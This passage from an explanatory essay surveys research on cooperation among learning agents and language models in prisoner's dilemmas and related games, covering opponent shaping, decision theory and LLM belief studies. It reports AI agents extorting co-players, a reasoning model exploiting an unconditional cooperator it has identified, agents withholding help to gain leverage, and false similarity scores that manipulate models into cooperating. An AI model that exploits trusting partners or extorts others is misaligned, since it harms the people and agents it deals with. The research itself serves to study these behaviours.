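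More cooperative strategies, including unconditional cooperation, could invade Bayesian tit-for-tat. Two Bayesian tit-for-tat players sometimes defect against each other because neither has a fixed strategy for the other to discover, while two unconditional cooperators never intend to defect. Patra and colleagues also simulated a population that began with constant defectors, and adding Bayesian tit-for-tat led to much more cooperation. But they left out every strategy that plays tit-for-tat or always cooperates in the rich state, so the simulation shows that Bayesian tit-for-tat can displace selfish strategies, not that it would last among cooperative ones.

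A player that infers how altruistic its opponent is may not do best by matching that altruism exactly. According to the earlier *Inferring to C or not to C* (2023), a Bayesian player that was less altruistic than its opponent seemed to be could outperform a wider range of strategies. A more generous player did better when the benefits of cooperation were large relative to its cost.

### Shaping what another agent learns

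Self-interested agents can also reach cooperation by trying to influence what their co-players learn. The idea goes back to Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, whose method is known as LOLA. Write θ₁ and θ₂ for two agents' strategies and V₁ and V₂ for their expected payoffs. A naive learner treats θ₂ as fixed and adjusts θ₁ in whichever direction raises V₁. A LOLA agent instead tries to raise

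V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = η × ∂V₂/∂θ₂

Δθ₂ is the learning step the agent expects the other agent to take next, and η sets its size. The step depends on θ₁, so the agent can choose its own strategy partly to influence what the other learns.

In Foerster and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 1 and raises its partner's by 2. Suppose an agent cooperates with probability x after its partner cooperates and y after its partner defects. By cooperating, the partner loses 1 now and gains an average of 2(x − y) in the next round, so it will learn to cooperate if x − y is above one half. If the partner usually defects, a LOLA agent still has a reason to reward its occasional cooperation, because the reward changes what the partner does later, while a naive learner ignores this effect and has no reason to.

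Two naive learners earned 0.01 each per round, on a scale where mutual defection is worth 0 and mutual cooperation 1. Two LOLA agents earned 0.96 each, usually by learning tit-for-tat. When a LOLA agent met a naive learner, the LOLA agent earned 0.72 and the learner earned 0.46, much more than the learner would have earned with another naive learner.

A LOLA agent in effect assigns a probability of 1 to its co-player being a naive learner, which is false when the co-player is another LOLA agent. *COLA* (2022) reports that such agents behave "arrogantly", since each expects to shape the other without adapting in return. The original method also needs access to the other agent's strategy. Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA with and without this access in the Coin Game, where two agents collect coins on a grid and each loses points when the other takes a coin of its colour. LOLA agents took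 coins of their own colour about 80 per cent of the time when they could read each other's strategies, and about 60 per cent when they had to estimate them from behaviour.

### From inference to extortion to cooperation

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, obtained cooperation without building in any assumption about how co-players learn. They trained small neural networks on a 100-round prisoner's dilemma, again with a cost of 1 and a benefit of 2. They used sequence models, which choose each move based on the whole history of the match.

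Each agent played half its matches against another learning agent and half against a fixed strategy, without being told which. Each fixed strategy consisted of five random probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Weis and colleagues used two training methods, A2C and a new one in which the agent learns to predict the course of a match and simulates 15 rounds ahead before it moves. With both methods, the learning agents came to cooperate with each other.

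The agents can't have learned to cooperate simply by playing against the fixed strategies. A partner that responds only to the agent's last move cooperates with probability x if the agent cooperated and y if it defected. Defecting is the best reply unless x − y is above one half, which happens only one time in eight when x and y are random.

The explanation comes from Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*. Weis and colleagues tested it one step at a time:

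1. They trained an agent only against fixed strategies. It learned to work out during a match which strategy it faced and to switch to the best reply, with no further change to its network.
2. They froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned extortion, using the first agent's readiness to adapt to draw it into cooperating on unequal terms.
3. They trained two extortioners against each other. Each pushed the other towards cooperation during a match, and training then reinforced the change in both.

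The third step works only because the extortioners keep adapting. If two fixed extortioners each insisted on three times the other's gain, both would gain nothing, because both demands can be met only when both gains are zero. But the best reply to an extortioner is to cooperate fully, so two extortioners that are still learning each have a reason to cooperate more. However, some pairs trained with A2C moved towards cooperation in the third step and later fell back into mutual defection.

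Weis and colleagues also ran two controls with both training methods. In one, learning agents trained only with each other and ended in mutual defection. With no variety among their partners, they had little reason to learn to adapt during a match.

In the other control, the agents met the same mixture of partners but were told at the start of each match either the fixed strategy's five probabilities or that the partner was another learner. These agents also ended in mutual defection. An agent with this information can learn one way of playing against fixed strategies and another against learners. It no longer has to watch how a learner plays to decide how to respond, so the learner has less chance to influence it. Knowing more about the partner left both agents worse off, and it would also have left the modeller who cooperated with an impostor in the ten-round prisoner's dilemma worse off.

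### Caring about one's own kind and responding to pressure

The Reciprocator would treat some partners in the opposite way to Weis and colleagues' agents. A Reciprocator that is confident its partner is also a Reciprocator will cooperate even if they never meet again. A self-interested learner has no reason to cooperate in that case, because its partner will have no later chance to reward it.

With tit-for-tat as the partner, a self-interested learner that can see the effect of its moves will cooperate, because this pays. A Reciprocator that became certain it was playing tit-for-tat would defect, because tit-for-tat doesn't share its utility function and the Reciprocator considers only the current round. The two would then be stuck in mutual defection. (While both are cooperating, though, it has little evidence by which to tell tit-for-tat from another Reciprocator.)

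Cooperation under pressure may also depend on the agents' limitations. Weis and colleagues set every match at 100 rounds because that was enough for their small networks to behave as if the game had no end. A more capable network might learn to count the rounds, and cooperation could then unravel from the last one, a problem that doesn't arise between reciprocators that recognise each other.

Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, combined parts of both approaches. They trained a rule that adjusts an agent's strategy after each match, using only the agent's own experience. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agent got a naive learner to cooperate in 92.9 per cent of rounds by the end, but itself cooperated in only 16.4 per cent. When two copies of the agent played each other, they cooperated in 99.8 per cent of the final rounds.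 However, when copies met during training, Lee and colleagues credited each with the average of the two payoffs. This gave the agent a reason to value its copies' payoffs, much as the Reciprocator's designers gave their agent a reason to value its own kind.

### Larger games

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' games are varied, but all of them involve handing out payoffs that everyone can see. Tracking what each group of players has seen also requires much more computation as players are added, because the number of groups can double with each extra player if different players witness different events.

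Weis and colleagues tested only the prisoner's dilemma. They suggest that the same process could work for large language models, which adapt to what they read and train on varied material. That is plausible, but it might fail when a language model's instructions identify its counterpart as another AI agent. The model would then be in a similar position to the agents in their control, which knew who they faced and ended up defecting.

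Language models can learn to influence a co-player. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), the trained models exploited co-players with a range of starting strategies, and reduced their own cooperation faster when the co-player was initially more cooperative. Influence went only one way in that test, so the result resembles Weis and colleagues' second step without the third. In the Coin Game, Lee and colleagues' rule achieved no more than ordinary learning. In their 2025 paper on agents that predict themselves, Meulemans and colleagues called robust learning in games that mix cooperation and conflict an unsolved challenge.

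### If the mix of partners changed

Lee and colleagues' tournament gives some idea of what happens when agents meet partners unlike those they trained with. Agents built with two earlier methods, SHAPER and M-FOS, had trained only against naive learners, which give way under pressure. In Chicken, these agents drove straight ahead, and they scored lowest of all the entrants when they played copies of themselves. A version of M-FOS that had also trained against another M-FOS agent came close to full cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

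Weis and colleagues did not change the mix of training partners after their agents had learned to cooperate. If training continued without the fixed strategies, the agents might stop adapting to their partners and stop cooperating. The control without varied partners doesn't show whether this would happen, because those agents had never learned to cooperate.

If training stopped instead, a new agent could learn to exploit the trained agents. The frozen agent in the second step could be extorted, but it had never trained with other learners. A better test would be to freeze agents trained in the full mixture and train a new agent against them.

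A Reciprocator copes well with a change in how common each type is, at least in long matches, because it loses little before it recognises a selfish partner. A type missing from its list is a bigger problem. Suppose an agent of a new type values others' payoffs at half its own. In the give-or-keep game it always gives, because 3 × 0.5 is more than 1. A Reciprocator that saw it give after a refusal would mistake it for an altruist and exploit it.

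Qi and Vul's agents made a similar mistake. Their list of possible types did not include tit-for-tat. When the game was always some form of prisoner's dilemma, the selfish agents treated tit-for-tat as selfish too, because it defected after they had defected against it.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues suggest that future agents could learn their prior from successive partners and discover new types. This would help a Reciprocator predict the newcomer correctly, but its utility function would still give no weight to the newcomer's payoff.

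## Whether likeness to oneself is evidence about another's choice

The Bayesian Reciprocator cooperates with agents of its own kind because its designers made it value those agents' payoffs. An agent that cares only about its own payoff might also cooperate with its own kind, because if two players reason in the same way, each player's choice is evidence about the other's.

### A prisoner's dilemma between copies

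In the simplest case, a modeller plays the prisoner's dilemma once with an exact copy of itself. The copy runs the same program on the same information, and the two can't communicate. Any reasoning that leads the modeller to cooperate or defect leads the copy to do the same. The modeller therefore gets 3 if it cooperates and 1 if it defects, and can't get the 5 or 0 that result when the players choose differently.

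The philosopher David Lewis argued in 1979 that this dilemma is equivalent to Newcomb's problem. In the usual version, given in the Effective Altruism Foundation's *Foundations of rational agency*, a player can take either a closed box alone or both that box and a clear one containing $1,000. A highly reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted that the player would take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty. The player can't affect what the predictor did, and the modeller can't affect what its copy does, but in both cases the agent's own choice is excellent evidence of the other's.

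Two theories of rational choice disagree about these cases. Evidential decision theory rates an action by the payoff the modeller should expect on learning that it had taken that action. Causal decision theory counts only what the action would bring about. Write a for the modeller's action, b for the other player's and u for the modeller's payoff. When a has no effect on b, the two ratings are:

Evidential value of a = Σ over b of P(b | a) × u(a, b)

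Causal value of a = Σ over b of P(b) × u(a, b)

With an exact copy, the evidential value is 3 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. Defecting has the higher causal value because it gives a higher payoff whatever the copy does.

### How much likeness is enough

Few players ever meet an exact copy. Let r be the probability that the other player makes the same choice as the modeller, whichever choice that is. The evidential value of cooperating is 3r, and that of defecting is r + 5(1 − r), or 5 − 4r. Cooperating is better when

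3r > 5 − 4r, or r > 5/7

which is about 71 per cent. If both players cooperate half the time overall, this is a correlation coefficient of 3/7, or 0.43.

The threshold changes if "similar" means something else. Suppose the other player is an exact copy with probability s and otherwise always defects. Cooperating is then worth 3s and defecting is worth 1, so s only has to be above 1/3 for cooperating to be better. If a player who isn't a copy always cooperates, the threshold is 1/2. A modeller told that a stranger is "40 per cent similar" needs to know which of these the figure measures before deciding what to do.

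With more players, a much weaker link between their choices is enough to favour cooperation. The Effective Altruism Foundation's agenda describes a game based on one by Douglas Hofstadter (1983), who called this kind of cooperation superrational. Twenty people, chosen for their rationality, each answer C or D without communicating. Answering C gives each of the other 19 people $2, and answering D gives $5 to the person who chose it. Each person gets $38 if everyone answers C and $5 if everyone answers D. Evidential reasoning favours C if choosing it raises a participant's probability that each of the others also chose C by more than 5/38, or about 13 percentage points.

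Likeness can also matter to a causal reasoner. A hunter who notices that he is inclined to hunt stag, and thinks most hunters resemble him, can raise his estimate of the probability that the other hunter will hunt stag. If that estimate passes three quarters, he should hunt stag under either theory. The theories differ only on whether his choice itself should count as further evidence.

### Objections and replies

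The causal theorist's central objection is that the copy's choice is already fixed. If the copy wrote down its answer an hour ago, a friend who could see it and wanted the modeller to do well would advise defecting, whatever the answer was. The modeller already knows what the friend would advise, so it should defect. On this view, a modeller that cooperates because cooperating is evidence that the copy cooperated mistakes evidence of a good outcome for a cause of it.

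An evidential theorist can reply that the friend's advice holds the copy's answer fixed while varying the modeller's, even though the two can't differ given what the modeller knows. Pairs of evidential reasoners get 3 each, compared with 1 each for pairs of causal reasoners. The causal theorist answers that the cooperators were lucky in their partners, and that either would have got 5 by defecting. The evidential theorist points out that no copy ever gets 5. The two theorists disagree about what to hold constant when imagining the choice the modeller doesn't make, and no result of the game could settle that.

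Another objection uses a hypothetical case in which a gene causes both a craving to smoke and cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. A smoker is more likely to have the gene, so evidential reasoning seems to count against smoking, even though quitting would not prevent cancer. The standard reply, known as the tickle defence, is that a person can notice the craving before she decides. The craving is already evidence that she has the gene, and choosing to smoke adds no more.

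This reply weakens the evidential case for cooperating with players who are merely similar. If two players share only a cooperative temperament, the modeller can notice its own inclination and use it to predict the other player. Its final choice may then add no further evidence about the other's choice, in which case it should defect even by evidential reasoning. The final choice is still evidence if the players are alike down to the last step of deliberation, as exact copies are.

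A causal theorist can also question where the correlation comes from. Suppose records show that siblings make the same choice 90 per cent of the time. Most of those siblings probably chose without thinking about the records. A modeller that cooperates because of the records is reasoning differently, so the figure may not apply to it. An evidential theorist can accept this and look for data on people who reason as the modeller does, but such data will usually be scarce.

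Causal decision theory has its own difficulty, which is that it can recommend inconsistent choices over time. Before being copied, a causal reasoner would want to program itself to cooperate with its copies, because that decision would affect what both it and its copy do. Once the copy exists, it would want to defect. Meulemans and colleagues cite the philosopher Arif Ahmed, who has used thought experiments with this kind of inconsistency to argue for evidential decision theory. A causal theorist can reply that the reasoner has merely discovered the value of binding itself in advance, which is useful in many games.

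Under functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares set out in 2017, the modeller asks what would happen if every instance of its decision procedure gave a particular answer. It therefore cooperates with a copy of itself, but it has no reason to avoid smoking in the example, since the gene doesn't run its decision procedure. The Effective Altruism Foundation notes that academic philosophers have discussed the theory little in public, and that this discussion has been largely critical.

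### Agents that predict their own actions

In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans and colleagues describe agents that, unlike most Bayesian agents in earlier sections, learn from their own actions as well as from what happens to them. Each of the agent's hypotheses covers a whole "universe", including the agent itself, and predicts both its actions and its observations. If the agent thinks another player may share its program, its beliefs about itself and the other player are linked. When it considers an action, it updates its beliefs as if it had taken that action, then predicts the result, which is evidential reasoning.

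The main example is a repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, played by two identical agents. Both care only about the current round, so fear of retaliation gives neither a reason to cooperate. Each assigns probability α to the other being an identical copy, and probability 1 − α to the two players' policies having been drawn separately from the same list. Each is also unsure which policy on the list describes its own behaviour.

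In this game, cooperating always lowers an agent's payoff by 1, but if the other player is a copy, the same reasoning leads it to cooperate too, which adds 2. The agent therefore cooperates once it thinks the other player is more likely than not to be a copy. Each round in which the two make the same move raises that probability, because a copy was certain to match and an independent player might not have. Suppose 5 per cent of the policies on the list always defect and the rest settle every move in advance by a coin toss.

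| Rounds of mutual defection so far | Probability of a copy if α is 0.10 | Probability of a copy if α is 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.504 | 0.28 |
| Very many | They already cooperate | 0.45 |

Agents with a prior of 0.10 defect four times and then cooperate forever. Agents with a prior of 0.04 defect forever, because their record fits two unrelated players who always defect nearly as well as it fits copying. A causal reasoner with either prior would defect in every round.

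Meulemans and colleagues call the result a subjective embedded equilibrium. Each agent plays its best response to its own beliefs, counting its own actions as evidence, and correctly predicts what happens. They prove that in infinitely repeated games where players see each other's moves, such agents get arbitrarily close to this kind of equilibrium. The proof requires the agents' priors to contain a grain of truth about the whole universe, including the agents themselves. A construction related to reflective oracles provides such priors.

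Both columns of the table end in an equilibrium, so the theorem doesn't show that the agents will cooperate. The beliefs that support cooperation can also be false, because an agent that always cooperates never tests them by defecting. Meulemans and colleagues show that in a broader setting, where agents see only part of what happens and don't know how rewards arise, any fixed, non-random behaviour is an equilibrium for some set of beliefs, so the outcome depends heavily on the prior.

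Meulemans and colleagues argue for a prior that favours likeness on grounds of simplicity. Solomonoff's prior, a formal version of Occam's razor, halves a hypothesis's probability for every extra bit needed to describe it. Describing two unrelated agents takes about twice as many bits as describing one, while describing two copies takes one program and a short instruction to use it twice. They prove that under such a prior an agent's policy always carries some information about its environment, which may include other agents.

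However, two players' choices can carry information about each other without being the same. A player that runs the modeller's program and then does the opposite is also simple to describe. If the instruction to reverse the answer took three extra bits, the prior would favour copies over opposites by 8 to 1. That would be enough for cooperation if copies and opposites were the only possibilities, but the proof doesn't establish any such ratio. What the modeller learns about a particular stranger may also outweigh the prior's preference for copies.

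*A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation* (Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents built on foundation models, such as large language models, consistently reached stable cooperation in simple dilemmas when they planned optimally. The paper attributes this to the agents inferring that their partners were similar to themselves.

### Cooperation based on a similarity score

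Players can also use likeness to cooperate without settling the philosophical dispute. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2022), two people each submit a program to play on their behalf. Before acting, each program receives a number measuring how different the two programs are. Each person's choice of program affects this number, and so affects what the other program does. Even a causal reasoner may therefore submit a program that cooperates with similar ones.

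In one example, mutual cooperation pays each player 3, mutual defection pays each 1, and defecting against a cooperator pays 4 and leaves the cooperator with 0. Each player's program has a threshold. It receives a difference score, equal to the gap between the two thresholds plus a random error between 0 and 1, and cooperates if the score is no greater than its threshold. If both thresholds are 1, both programs always cooperate. If one player then lowers its threshold by a small amount d, its program defects with probability 2d, which raises that player's expected payoff by 2d. But the other program's score also rises, so it defects with probability d, which lowers the first player's expected payoff by 3d. Neither player therefore gains by lowering its threshold.

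Their main theorem shows that any outcome can be sustained by some measure of difference if it gives each player at least its minimax payoff, the lowest payoff the other player can force on it. A measure that takes only the values 0 and 1 is enough. The outcome can be lopsided. For example, if mutual cooperation pays 2 and successful defection pays 3, one player could always cooperate while the other cooperates only two times in three. A further theorem shows that under certain conditions the best equilibrium gives both players the same payoff. The measure must treat the players alike and rate no program as more similar to a given program than its own copy, and large differences must reveal little. Each player's payoff must also be a sum of separate contributions from the two players, which excludes the usual Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

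Oesterheld and colleagues then trained neural networks on a more complex dilemma, in which full cooperation paid −1 each and mutual defection −5. Networks that only took turns adapting to each other ended up defecting in all 26 runs. In another 28 runs, the networks first learned to do well against copies of themselves and against random opponents. Of these, 26 ended in partial cooperation, and the average payoff over all 28 was −2.77, a little over halfway from mutual defection to full cooperation. The networks cooperated almost fully after the initial training but quickly unlearned some of that cooperation. Oesterheld and colleagues warn that this training can produce agents that cooperate with opponents who are too different from them.

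### Feigned and real likeness

An exploiter wants the modeller to believe that they are alike, and then defects. In the repeated game with copies, it could match the modeller's moves until the modeller began to cooperate, and then defect. The modeller would get 0 instead of 1 in that round, but would defect from then on, because a single mismatch rules out an exact copy. In a game played once, the modeller could not correct the mistake.

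A false similarity score can deceive some language models into cooperating. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, found that recent models consistently defect in dilemmas played once. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, gave models a score for their similarity to the other player, and most cooperated when it was high. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so even when the score supposedly came from comparing coin tosses or die rolls. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 mostly ignored such scores, but still cooperated about 25 and 67 per cent of the time, respectively, when the score was 100 per cent. Kundu and colleagues caution against using similarity signals that agents can't verify.

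An honestly reported similarity score may still measure the wrong kind of likeness. Kundu and colleagues compared five models' answers on tests of morality, personality and decision theory, and found similarity scores between 62 and 99 per cent. Yet one model, GPT 5.4 mini, defected in the prisoner's dilemma whatever score it was shown, so a partner that cooperated because of a high score would have got nothing. GPT 5.4 mini often treated the other player's decision as independent of its own.

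Better evidence would come from choices that resemble the one the modeller is about to make and carry the same temptation to defect, since an exploiter has no reason to answer a personality test differently from the modeller. The questions should also be new and the answers private, so that the exploiter can't copy them. But if the exploiter has a copy of the modeller's program, it can use that program to pass every test and a different one to make the real choice.

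To rule this out, the modeller needs evidence about the program that will make the choice. One long-known solution is a program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. An exploiter can't add an instruction to betray without making its program different, which would trigger defection. But the rule also leads to defection against a program that differs by one character, even one that would have cooperated. For agents built on language models, Kundu and colleagues note that an exact match would require the same underlying model, numerical precision, surrounding software and instructions. Two users who give the same model different instructions may therefore have agents that choose differently.

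A looser test would accept more sincere partners but make cheating easier for an exploiter. In the threshold game, if the score reflects only a fraction k of the real difference between the programs, an agent that lowers its threshold by d gains (1 + k)d and loses 3kd. Cheating therefore benefits an exploiter when k is below one half, meaning that it can hide more than half of the difference.

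## What language models infer about other players

A language model's prior about other players comes from the text and feedback used in training, and from whatever the prompt says about the game. Nobody writes it down, unlike the priors in earlier sections, which were specified or could at least be calculated. Researchers can look for it in the model's moves, its answers to questions about the other player, and the activity inside its network, but these sources often give conflicting evidence.

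According to *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), the vast majority of the reasons that models gave for their moves in repeated prisoner's dilemmas involved some modelling of the opponent. But the two language models that classified these reasons disagreed in 424 cases, largely because one counted only explicit hypotheses as modelling, such as that the opponent was playing tit-for-tat. An explanation may also have little to do with how the model chose its move.

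### Reading a belief after every sentence

*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) followed a model's beliefs while it reasoned. The model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, has 14 billion parameters and writes out its reasoning before it answers. It played 250 prisoner's dilemma games of 30 rounds, 50 against each of five fixed strategies. The payoffs were the usual 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each prompt gave the payoffs, the last ten rounds of play and a 70 per cent chance of another round. The prompts did not name the game or reveal the opponent's strategy.

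After each sentence of reasoning, the researchers cut the text short and asked the model, in multiple-choice form, which of the five strategies the opponent was using and whether the model would cooperate or defect. They recorded the probability that the model gave each option. The probabilities for the first question resemble a posterior over five opponent types, although the researchers supplied the list of types.

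| Opponent | Right identification before reasoning | Right identification after reasoning | Probability of best action before reasoning | Probability of best action after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 2% | 88% | 27% | 83% |
| Always defects | 91% | 96% | 34% | 94% |
| Tosses a coin | 0% | 26% | 32% | 87% |
| Trigger | 10% | 21% | 41% | 88% |
| Tit-for-tat | 49% | 51% | 71% | 35% |

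The model rarely recognised the coin-tosser but still played well against it, because defecting is the best reply to a player that doesn't react to your moves. The score against Trigger overstates how well the model played, because once the model has set Trigger off, defecting again counts as the best action. Against tit-for-tat, reasoning barely improved the model's ability to identify the strategy and made its choice of move much worse.

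The model's beliefs about its opponent tended to settle before its choice of move. Its belief about a constant defector typically reached its final value 29 per cent of the way through the reasoning, and its belief about tit-for-tat 88 per cent of the way through, while it settled on a move at about 98 per cent. For all five opponents, changes in belief predicted later changes in the intended move better than the reverse, though the difference was small for Trigger. These results concern timing and don't establish that the beliefs caused the moves. The researchers showed that deleting a sentence could change the text that followed, but they didn't alter a belief directly to see whether the move changed with it.

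### Exploiting a cooperator and misjudging a reciprocator

In one game against the unconditional cooperator, the model cooperated for seven rounds and then defected for the other 23. Over all 50 such games, the average probability it assigned to the correct type rose from 0.65 in the first ten rounds to 1.0 in the last ten, while its probability of defecting rose from 0.60 to 0.98. The model used an accurate belief about a cooperative partner to exploit that partner, as did the people who took everything from a trusting machine.

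Seven rounds of mutual cooperation can't distinguish an unconditional cooperator from Trigger, so the model's first defection was a gamble. With a 70 per cent chance of each further round, permanent defection has an expected payoff of about 16.7 against an unconditional cooperator and 7.3 against Trigger, compared with 10 for continued cooperation. The gamble is worthwhile if the model assigns a probability of more than about 29 per cent to the unconditional cooperator and the rest to Trigger.

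When the other player used tit-for-tat, the model often identified the strategy correctly and then changed its mind. In 94.6 per cent of the rounds that ended with a wrong identification, the model had reached the right one earlier in its reasoning. In the tenth round of one game, it was almost certain of tit-for-tat from about the 50th sentence to the 67th. It then reconsidered one of its own earlier defections, and by the 75th sentence it no longer believed the other player was using tit-for-tat and its probability of defecting was rising. The 94.6 per cent figure probably overstates how close the model came to succeeding. Its belief fluctuated a lot and was right about half the time before it started reasoning, so many traces would have reached the right answer at some point.

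Over a whole game, the average probability the model assigned to tit-for-tat fell from 0.56 in the first ten rounds to 0.43 in the last ten, and the probability of defecting rose from 0.55 to 0.73. As mutual defections accumulated, the model increasingly mistook a reciprocator for a constant defector, much as Kelley and Stahelski's competitive players came to see everyone as competitive.

Some of these mistakes were unavoidable given what the model could see. After ten mutual defections, the visible record fits tit-for-tat, a constant defector and a Trigger player responding to an earlier defection equally well. The model could have told the first two apart by cooperating for two rounds. This loses an average of 1.7 against a constant defector and gains about 3.7 against tit-for-tat, so it is worth trying if the chance of tit-for-tat is above about 32 per cent. The model gave tit-for-tat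 an average probability of 0.43, but in some games it was fairly sure of tit-for-tat, while in the others it had almost ruled it out and so had no reason to run the test.

The researchers also estimated which words each layer of the network favoured as the model reasoned. In one round against tit-for-tat, words about exploitation appeared in these estimates 605 tokens (short pieces of text) before the model wrote one. Such words were most common against the coin-tosser and the unconditional cooperator. They don't show whether the model was guarding against exploitation or considering exploiting the other player.

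### Information that doesn't reach the move

Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, found a much weaker link between belief and action. They tested Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B on repeated two-action games, a three-player version of Kuhn poker and a word game with a hidden impostor. In the repeated games, the opponent chose at random with fixed probabilities, and the model had to reply with only the letter of its action.

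Sobotka and colleagues measured the model's beliefs by asking it directly and by fitting a probe, a simple linear formula that predicts a hidden fact, such as the opponent's probabilities, from the network's internal activity. The probe was more accurate than the model's own answers in four of five tasks. The exception was predicting the secret word in the word game, which required a cruder probe.

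They then calculated that the model would have earned more in about 95 per cent of the repeated games if it had played a best response to the belief the probe recovered. That count includes small gains, but the average loss was considerable, with Llama achieving only 34.4 per cent of the possible improvement over random play. A probe fitted to the right answers shows only that the information is present, not that the model holds it as a belief. However, the models would also have done better by acting on the beliefs they stated.

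Part of the trouble was that the models favoured whichever action was labelled "A". They often gave A a probability above 0.9 when it was the best response to the decoded belief, but gave B much less when B was best. Sobotka and colleagues also pushed the models' internal activity towards a different belief about the opponent. In the repeated games, this moved play in the expected direction in around 70 per cent of trials, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Writing the decoded belief into the prompt changed the models' moves more, but didn't reliably raise their payoffs.

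Early in a repeated game, changes in the decoded belief were close to what Bayes' rule requires. By round 10, their correlation with the correct changes had fallen below half its starting value, and the models were reacting too little to new evidence. The models also had trouble combining steps. The larger ones could usually tell two types of opponent apart when the prompt stated each type's probabilities, but their accuracy was sometimes close to chance when they had to work out those probabilities from each type's payoffs.

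The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Before Tirapongprasert and colleagues' model reasoned at length, it gave the best action a probability of at most 41 per cent against every opponent except tit-for-tat. Writing out the reasoning seems to connect what a model can detect with what it does, which can help or hurt its play. Capability also helps. Sobotka and colleagues found that the gap between belief and action in GPT-5.4 mini largely closed in games with two actions but reopened in games with three.

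### Telling a model who it is playing

A brief description of the other players can change what a model expects of them. *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (Kim, 2025) had 28 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google play a game in which each player guesses a number from 0 to 100, and the guess closest to two thirds of the average wins. A player who expects the others to guess randomly, averaging 50, should guess 33. A player who expects the others to guess 33 should guess 22, and repeating this reasoning without limit leads to 0. Each model played 50 times against "humans", 50 against other AI models and 50 against "AI models like you".

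Of the 28 models, 21 guessed lower against AI models than against humans. Twelve of these, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, typically guessed about 20 against humans and 0 against either kind of AI. The other nine, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, did not typically reach 0 against both kinds. The seven models that showed no clear pattern were mostly older or smaller. GPT-3.5 Turbo guessed 50 whichever opponents it was told it had. Kim interprets the pattern in the other 21 models as self-awareness, but a belief that AI models reason further than people do would be enough to explain it. The belief is reasonable where people are concerned, since they most often guess between 22 and 33, which usually puts the winning number between about 15 and 22.

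The effect of such labels on cooperation is harder to predict. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) used a 20-round game in which two players each receive 10 points a round and can put any number of them into a shared pot. Each point in the pot returns 0.8 points to each player, so a contribution raises the pair's total but lowers the contributor's own. The prompt described the other player either as "another AI agent" or, falsely, as the model itself. The table shows how much the second description changed the average contribution.

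| Model | Both prompts favour the common good, first wording | Same, second wording | Both prompts favour own payoff, first wording | Same, second wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.3 | −0.5 | +3.0 | +0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.4 | −0.3 | +3.3 | +0.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.1 | +0.4 | +2.0 | −0.5 |
| Qwen3 235B | −2.8 | −0.1 | +2.6 | −0.6 |

With the first wording, models with selfish instructions gave more to a supposed copy, and models with cooperative instructions gave less. In the second version, Long and Teplica rephrased the prompt, stopped repeating the opponent's name every round and no longer asked for reasoning, and most of the effect disappeared. In a later game among four real copies, Claude Sonnet 4 with cooperative instructions gave up to 2.5 points more when told that the others were copies, the reverse of its earlier tendency. Telling a model that it is playing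 a copy affects its behaviour in some settings, but these results don't support a general rule that models favour themselves.

One reason may be that similarity between players helps in some games but not in others. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) reports that when copies of a model know they are copies, they do better in games such as the stag hunt, where both should do the same thing. They do worse in games where one must give way, because identical reasoning leads both to the same choice. Larger models were no better at this than smaller ones.

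A graded measure of similarity has a more regular effect. When Kundu and colleagues varied the similarity score in their prisoner's dilemma experiment, six of the nine models, including Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, always defected at 0 per cent and always cooperated at 100, completing the switch between 60 and 80. Under the researchers' theory, a score above 50 would have been enough for cooperation in this game. Oddly, Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70 per cent of the time at a score of 80 but never at 100. Each rate comes from only ten answers. The models reasoned mostly about their own payoffs and seldom about the common good. As the score rose, they more often treated the other player's choice as predictable from their own.

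Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 and Qwen 3.5 27B cooperated even when the prompt mentioned a similarity score but listed it as unavailable. Kundu and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Za, Panos and Cuheln, in which cooperation depended on whether a model expected the other player to reason the same way, not on whether both were the same model.

Models can also mistake allies for trading partners. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) studied teams in which agents could help each other at no loss to themselves, and analysed 8,807 private thoughts from 45 runs. Agents built on the less cooperative models deliberately withheld help to gain leverage or get something in exchange, even though unconditional sharing was the best policy.

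### Whether models still trust aggressors

In 2023, the worry was that language models trusted other players too much. *Welfare Diplomacy* (Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues, 2023) changed the scoring of Diplomacy, a board game in which seven countries negotiate in private and compete for territory. One country normally wins by conquest, but in this version each country earns points every year equal to the supply centres it holds minus its military units, so all seven can score well by disarming.

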